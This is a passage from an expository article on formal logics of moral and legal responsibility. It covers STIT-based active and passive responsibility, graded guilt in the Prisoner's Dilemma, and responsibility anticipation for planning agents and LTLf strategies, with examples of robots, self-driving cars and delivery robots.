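Kᵢᵖᵒˢᵗ[i]φ → Kᵢⁱⁿᵗ[i]φ

So an agent who knows afterwards that their own action guaranteed φ already knew it when choosing. This follows from how the operators are constructed. If i knows [i]φ ex post, then [i]φ is true, so φ is true throughout i's actual choice. Every situation that i cannot rule out ex interim belongs to that same choice, so [i]φ is true in all of them, and i knows it ex interim.

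The proof uses ex post knowledge only to show that [i]φ is true, so it establishes a stronger result: [i]φ → Kᵢⁱⁿᵗ[i]φ. Once agents have chosen, they know everything that their choice guarantees. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen blame the third problem on the article's treatment of actions as taking effect instantly, but the proof does not depend on timing. It assumes only that the relation used to interpret [i] also narrows i's knowledge. The proof would fail if ex interim knowledge instead kept every situation in which i performs an action with the same label, including situations at other moments.

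As Ramírez Abarca and Broersen describe the construction, Luther cannot unwittingly guarantee that L explodes. A modeller can avoid this by treating Ethan's earlier success or failure as a choice made at the same time as Luther's. Cutting red then no longer guarantees the explosion, so Luther can fail to know what will happen, but he is only passively responsible. The same approach preserves Ethan's excuse if nature "chooses" which detonator he picks up.

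Ramírez Abarca and Broersen propose different definitions, with a single knowledge operator Kᵢ that isn't tied to a particular stage. They add X for "at the next moment" and Y for "at the previous moment", and let actions take effect one moment later.

- Ex ante: □Kᵢ□Xφ. Whatever anyone now chooses, i knows that φ is bound to be true next.
- Ex interim: Kᵢ[i]Xφ. Agent i knows that its choice guarantees φ.
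- Ex post: XKᵢY[Agt]Xφ. At the next moment, i knows that everyone's choices together guaranteed φ.

With these definitions, Luther knows ex interim that L will explode in the second version of the story and does not know it in the first, although his cut guarantees the explosion in both. What agents know ex post depends on what they can find out. The explosion is too powerful for anyone to tell which bomb went off, so in the second version Benji never learns that Luther set off L. If disapproval is defined as requiring knowledge, Benji therefore cannot disapprove of Luther for it.

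### Guilt as a number

The definitions so far make guilt all or nothing. Lorini (2017), in *A Formal Theory of Moral Agents*, presents a version with degrees, from work with Roland Mühlenbernd. It gives every outcome of a game a number for its ideality, meaning how well it satisfies a norm, and gives each player i a sensitivity κᵢ to that norm. Then:

Guiltᵢ = κᵢ × (the best ideality i could have secured, given what the others did − the actual ideality)

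The gap in brackets is a graded form of passive responsibility. The player tries to maximise their ordinary payoff minus their guilt.

Lorini applies this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Let both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. The norm is one of fairness, inspired by John Rawls, and the ideality of an outcome is the lowest payoff that anyone receives. A player with sensitivity κ then has these payoffs after subtracting guilt:

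| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 − κ |
| **Defect** | 5 − 3κ | 1 |

Defecting against a cooperator lowers the ideality from 3 to 0, which reduces the defector's utility by 3κ. Cooperation is therefore better against a cooperator if 3 > 5 − 3κ, which means κ > 2/3. Against a defector, defection is better however sensitive the player is. Two sufficiently sensitive players thus have two stable outcomes, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and which one they reach depends on what they expect of each other.

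In the top right cell, a player who cooperates and is exploited feels guilt of κ, because defecting too would have raised the lowest payoff from 0 to 1. This is odd, because only that player would have gained. The definition of guilt without numbers has the same result, since the exploited player is passively responsible for the unfair outcome, knows it ex post, and thinks it ought not to have happened.

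Other formal theories of guilt do not imply that an exploited cooperator feels guilty. *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a formula from the economists Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg, in which a player feels guilty for leaving the other with less than the player thinks the other expected. An exploited cooperator feels no guilt under this formula, because the other player has received the highest payoff in the game. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) includes a model of inequity aversion in which only the better-off player feels guilt, while the worse-off player feels envy.

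The extra guilt also makes cooperation riskier. With κ = 1, a player should cooperate only if the chance that the other will cooperate is above 2/3. Without the exploited player's guilt, a chance above 1/2 would be enough. Even so, Lorini reports simulations of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, with players who learn from each other's past moves, in which players more sensitive to the norm tended to gain more in the long term. Evolution favoured relatively high sensitivity in the simulations that included it.

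## Responsibility of and for artificial agents

The stated aims of *A logical analysis of responsibility attribution* concern emotion theory and collective responsibility, not machines. Lorini applied its definitions of responsibility to artificial agents in later papers with other co-authors. The definitions carry over easily because they refer only to an agent's choices and information. For example, one can ask whether a robot could have prevented a spill without deciding whether a robot can deserve blame.

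### From single choices to plans

Because a machine usually has to choose a whole course of action, Parker and colleagues define responsibility for plans, which are fixed sequences of actions, one per time step. A joint plan gives every agent a plan and, together with a starting state, determines a single history. Outcomes are formulas of LTLf (linear temporal logic on finite traces), which can express that something holds next, eventually, always, or until something else does. Each agent knows what every action does but not what the others plan, and may be unsure of the starting state.

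Active and passive responsibility are defined as before, but with plans instead of single choices. Agent i is contributively responsible for φ if i belongs to a group J whose plans guarantee φ, but the group's plans without i's do not. This is the test [J]φ ∧ ¬[J∖{i}]φ applied to plans. Parker and colleagues adapt it from the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, and motivate it with the example of three men who push a car off a cliff when two would have been enough. The committee's unanimous vote has the same structure, so all three members are contributively responsible for the measure.

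An agent anticipates responsibility for φ under a plan if it would bear that responsibility in at least one history it considers possible under the plan. A member of the committee who intends to vote yes anticipates passive responsibility for the measure, because the other two may split. If all three then vote yes, none of them bears this responsibility. The responsibility void therefore exists only after the vote, and a member who thinks ahead has a reason to vote no.

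Parker and colleagues generalise this point by proving that if φ is avoidable and no agent's plan anticipates passive responsibility for φ, then φ does not occur. If every member of the committee thinks the measure is wrong and chooses a plan that does not anticipate passive responsibility for it, they will defeat it without talking to one another, even though no single member can block it.

The theorem helps only if every agent has such a plan. The two people whose plant dies if both or neither of them water it don't have one, because each anticipates passive responsibility for the plant's death whether they water it or not.

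The main example is a self-driving car approaching a junction without knowing whether a second car has already crossed. At each of two time steps, each car can move or wait, and they collide if both move in the same step when neither has crossed. If both move immediately, the first car is passively responsible for the collision, because waiting one step would have avoided it. It is not actively responsible, because the second car could have waited too. If both cars wait throughout, the first car is actively responsible for its own failure to cross.

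Parker and colleagues also define an "agentive" version of active responsibility, which requires the agent to know that its plan guarantees the outcome. They prove that an agent always has a plan that does not anticipate this responsibility for a given bad outcome, and suggest that checking plans for it could be a step towards provably safe planning agents. But this check is weak. A car that drives straight into the junction passes it, because the second car might wait. Checking for passive responsibility is too strict, since any plan that includes a move might end in a collision the car could have avoided, so only a car that never crosses passes. Parker and colleagues leave comparing plans across several outcomes to future work.

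Requiring that an agent knew the outcome might occur does not relax the check for passive responsibility, because agents in Parker and colleagues' model treat every plan of the other agents as possible and so always know this. Parker and colleagues think it would be more intuitive to require that the outcome was reasonably likely, but their model has no probabilities.

They also outline how existing planning software could check for responsibility. This software takes a list of actions, a starting state and a goal, written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), and searches for a plan that reaches the goal. To test for passive responsibility, a programmer confirms that φ occurs, fixes the actions of everyone except i, and sets "φ does not occur" as the goal. If the software finds a plan, i could have prevented φ. Testing for active responsibility requires two searches. A search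 over all joint plans must find a way to avoid φ, and a search with only i's actions fixed must find none.

Anticipating passive responsibility requires two copies of the world, in which the other agents act identically. The software looks for a case where φ occurs in the copy where i follows its plan but not in the other. Parker and colleagues give code fragments for agents that lift tables but did not build a full implementation. They show that attributing and anticipating passive responsibility are both NP-complete, like many ordinary planning problems. Attributing contributive responsibility appears to be harder, because the number of groups to test grows exponentially with the number of agents.

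### The robot and the plant

A fixed plan cannot respond to events. De Giacomo and colleagues replace plans with strategies, in which each action depends on what has happened so far. The environment has strategies too, and an environment specification, also written in LTLf, defines which of them are possible. At each step the robot acts first and the environment responds.

Their robot looks after a plant for one day. It can water the plant in the morning, in the evening, at both times or not at all, and rain may fall at either time. Suppose the plant needs water exactly once. The table shows how many times the plant gets water, with each shower counting as one watering.

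| | No rain | Rain in the morning | Rain in the evening | Rain at both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Water morning and evening** | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| **Water in the morning only** | **1** | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **Never water** | 0 | **1** | **1** | 2 |

If the robot waters the plant in the morning and it rains in the evening, the plant gets too much water. Given the same weather, the robot could have prevented this by doing nothing, so it is passively responsible. But a robot that does nothing on a dry day is passively responsible too. Since the robot cannot foresee the weather, every strategy risks passive responsibility. *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* notes that this is usually the case, so an instruction to avoid all passive responsibility would often be impossible to follow.

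De Giacomo and colleagues therefore define a narrower kind, which they called "inexcusable" passive responsibility in 2024 and "strong" passive responsibility in the version published in 2025. Suppose the robot is passively responsible for φ, because its strategy σ led to φ and some other strategy σ′ would have avoided φ against the same environment strategy. The responsibility is inexcusable if some such σ′ also dominates σ, meaning that σ′ avoids φ against every environment strategy that σ does. Not knowing the weather then doesn't excuse the robot, because σ′ would have been at least as good in any weather.

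Watering only in the morning succeeds in some weather where never watering fails, and vice versa, so neither strategy dominates the other. Watering twice never succeeds, so every other strategy dominates it, and a robot that waters twice has no excuse on any day when another strategy would have worked. Whether the robot has an excuse also depends on the goal. If the plant needs water at least once, watering in the morning guarantees success, so a robot that lets the plant dry out has no excuse.

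The table omits one sensible strategy, which is to wait and see whether it rains in the morning and water in the evening only if it did not. This succeeds on a dry day and on a day with rain only in the morning, so it does at least as well as morning watering in every column and better in one. Yet De Giacomo and colleagues count morning watering as excusable, because in their model the weather can react to the robot. Suppose it rains only in the evening, and only if the robot did not water in the morning. Morning watering then succeeds, while the wait-and-see strategy overwaters the plant.

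Real weather does not depend on whether the robot waters, but an environment specification cannot express this. A specification rules out individual histories, and every combination of watering and rain is a possible history. The robot is therefore excused because of weather that reacts to watering, which never occurs. The same limitation can make passive responsibility absurdly broad. On a dry day, what happened is compatible with weather that would have produced rain if the robot had watered, so the robot counts as passively responsible for the lack of rain, though not inexcusably.

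### Doing one's best, and checking it

Computer scientists who study how to generate strategies automatically already had names for the relevant properties. A winning strategy achieves a goal against every possible environment. A dominant strategy dominates every other strategy. A best-effort strategy is one that no other strategy strictly dominates, meaning that none does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. De Giacomo and colleagues prove three equivalences:

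- An agent anticipates passive responsibility for φ exactly when its strategy is not dominant for avoiding φ.
- It anticipates inexcusable passive responsibility for φ exactly when its strategy is not best-effort for avoiding φ.
- It is actively responsible for φ exactly when its strategy is winning for φ and some other strategy could have avoided φ in some environment.

Dominant strategies often do not exist, but best-effort strategies always do, so an agent can always avoid anticipating inexcusable responsibility. If a dominant strategy exists, the best-effort strategies are exactly the dominant ones, and if a winning strategy exists, they are exactly the winning ones. An agent that chooses a best-effort strategy for avoiding φ therefore also avoids anticipating ordinary passive responsibility whenever it can.

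The algorithms translate formulas into automata, machines that read a history step by step and accept it if the formula is true. To check whether a strategy is winning for φ, they combine automata for the strategy, the environment specification and ¬φ. If the combination accepts no history, the strategy is winning. To check dominance, they look for two histories that share an environment strategy, where the agent's strategy fails in one and an alternative succeeds in the other.

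Checking for best effort requires solving a game. The algorithm labels each situation as winning if the agent can force success from there, pending if success is only possible, and losing otherwise. A best-effort strategy must always succeed from winning situations and keep success possible in pending ones.

The computational complexity depends on whether the outcome formula or the environment specification grows. The table gives the results reported in *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* for each.

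| Problem | Outcome formula | Environment specification |
|---|---|---|
| Active responsibility | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Anticipating passive responsibility | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Attributing passive responsibility | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Anticipating inexcusable responsibility | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Attributing inexcusable responsibility | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

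The time needed to solve a 2EXPTIME-complete problem can grow as an exponential of an exponential. All five problems are polynomial in the size of the strategy, and attribution is also polynomial in the length of the history. The kind of responsibility most useful for designing agents is therefore the hardest to check, at least in the worst case.

The last row of the table depends on a step that does not match the definition of inexcusable responsibility. To attribute this responsibility after the event, the algorithm keeps only the environment strategies that fit the actual history and checks whether the agent's strategy is best-effort against those. The agent's strategy produces the same bad history against all of them, so any alternative that succeeds against even one strictly dominates it. The algorithm therefore attributes inexcusable responsibility wherever there is ordinary passive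 responsibility. For example, it would hold the robot that waters in the morning before evening rain inexcusably responsible, though the definition excuses it. The comparison of strategies has to cover every environment that was possible beforehand, and the algorithm should use the history only to establish what the environment actually did. The results on anticipation do not have this problem.

De Giacomo and colleagues describe their work as theoretical and report no experiments or working system. They assume a single agent, a fully observable history and a specification that describes the environment correctly. Their algorithms also need the agent's strategy as an explicit finite-state machine, which a trained neural network does not provide.

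Without probabilities, the excuse applies too easily. Even in a desert, a robot that never waters the plant is making its best effort to have it watered exactly once, because a single shower is possible. *Responsibility-aware Strategic Reasoning in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) instead models several agents and includes probabilities. It computes joint strategies that achieve a required outcome while balancing each agent's reward against its share of expected responsibility, so that no agent gains by changing strategy alone.

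In 2026, Karimian, Khan and Lespérance argued in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* that what De Giacomo and colleagues call causal responsibility is strategic responsibility, which concerns the options an agent had. On Karimian and colleagues' account, doing nothing is not an actual cause, so a doctor whose absence leads to a patient's death had another option but did not cause the death. A guard who loads the gun that another guard fires does contribute causally. They define the two kinds of responsibility separately and then combine them. By their standard, the robot that never waters is strategically responsible for the dry plant but did not cause its condition. Their account of causation also helps with the late-arriving water at the tank, because it is designed for cases where one event achieves an effect before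 another can.

### People behind the machine

A person can also be responsible for what a machine does. In *Influence and Responsibility*, Lorini and Sartor (2015) analyse the responsibility that arises when one agent causes another to commit a violation. They compare it to an accomplice's indirect responsibility in law and suggest using it to govern multi-agent systems.

The following definition is a reconstruction from their general account of influence, in which one agent's choices affect what another agent will rationally choose. Let Ratⱼ mean that agent j chooses rationally by its own preferences, and let X again mean "at the next moment". Agent i influences j to bring about φ if:

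[i]X(Ratⱼ → [j]φ) ∧ ¬□X(Ratⱼ → [j]φ)

Agent i's choice guarantees that agent j, if rational, will next see to it that φ, and this was not settled before i chose. If φ is a violation and j then rationally commits it and is actively responsible for it, i bears influence-based responsibility.

Suppose a delivery robot prefers the ring road to a pedestrian street where robots are banned, and prefers either route to staying in the depot. A dispatcher deletes the ring road from the robot's map, so it takes the pedestrian street. The dispatcher bears influence-based responsibility for the violation, because deleting the ring road ensured that a robot with those preferences would commit it. The dispatcher is not actively responsible under the original definition, because the robot could have stayed in the depot. Lorini and Sartor's example of the fruit on the table has the same structure.

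Influence also distinguishes the dispatcher from a bystander who failed to switch the robot off. Both could have prevented the violation, but only the dispatcher led the robot to commit it.

In 2021 Lorini and Sartor analysed controllability as influenceability. In the notation above, i can control whether j brings about φ if some choice available to i would influence j to do so. This is expressed by putting ◇ in front of the whole influence formula. The dispatcher can control whether the robot keeps off the pedestrian street, because leaving the ring road on the map is enough to make it do so. The dispatcher doesn't need to choose the robot's route, but must know its preferences well enough to tell which choice will have this effect.

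A responsibility gap arises when an autonomous system causes harm and nobody had enough control or foresight to deserve blame for it. Control and foresight are harder to have when a system learns its own behaviour. Philosophers disagree about whether such gaps exist. Some argue that many people are responsible for harm caused by AI, including designers, owners and operators. Others point out that even then, victims may struggle to make sense of what happened, because resentment and forgiveness normally respond to a wrongdoer's motives and character.

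The formal definitions favour abundance for passive responsibility. Suppose the delivery robot has learned unpredictable preferences, enters the pedestrian street and injures someone. The company that deployed it is passively responsible because it could have prevented the injury by keeping the robot in the depot. Somebody is also always contributively responsible for an avoidable outcome, but this guarantee is less reassuring because the robot counts as an agent and may be the only one responsible for what happens once it is on the road. There is no influence-based responsibility if no dispatcher's choice ensured that the robot would enter the street.

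Whether the company has an excuse depends on how one describes the outcome. If the outcome is "the robot injures someone", keeping the robot in the depot always prevents it, so this option dominates deployment and the company's responsibility for any injury is inexcusable. This resembles strict liability, which is legal liability without fault, and it leaves out the robot's purpose. If the robot carries urgently needed medicine, one could instead describe the outcome as "the robot injures someone or the medicine does not arrive". Keeping the robot in the depot guarantees that outcome, so doing so no longer dominates deployment, and the company may have an excuse for the same injury.
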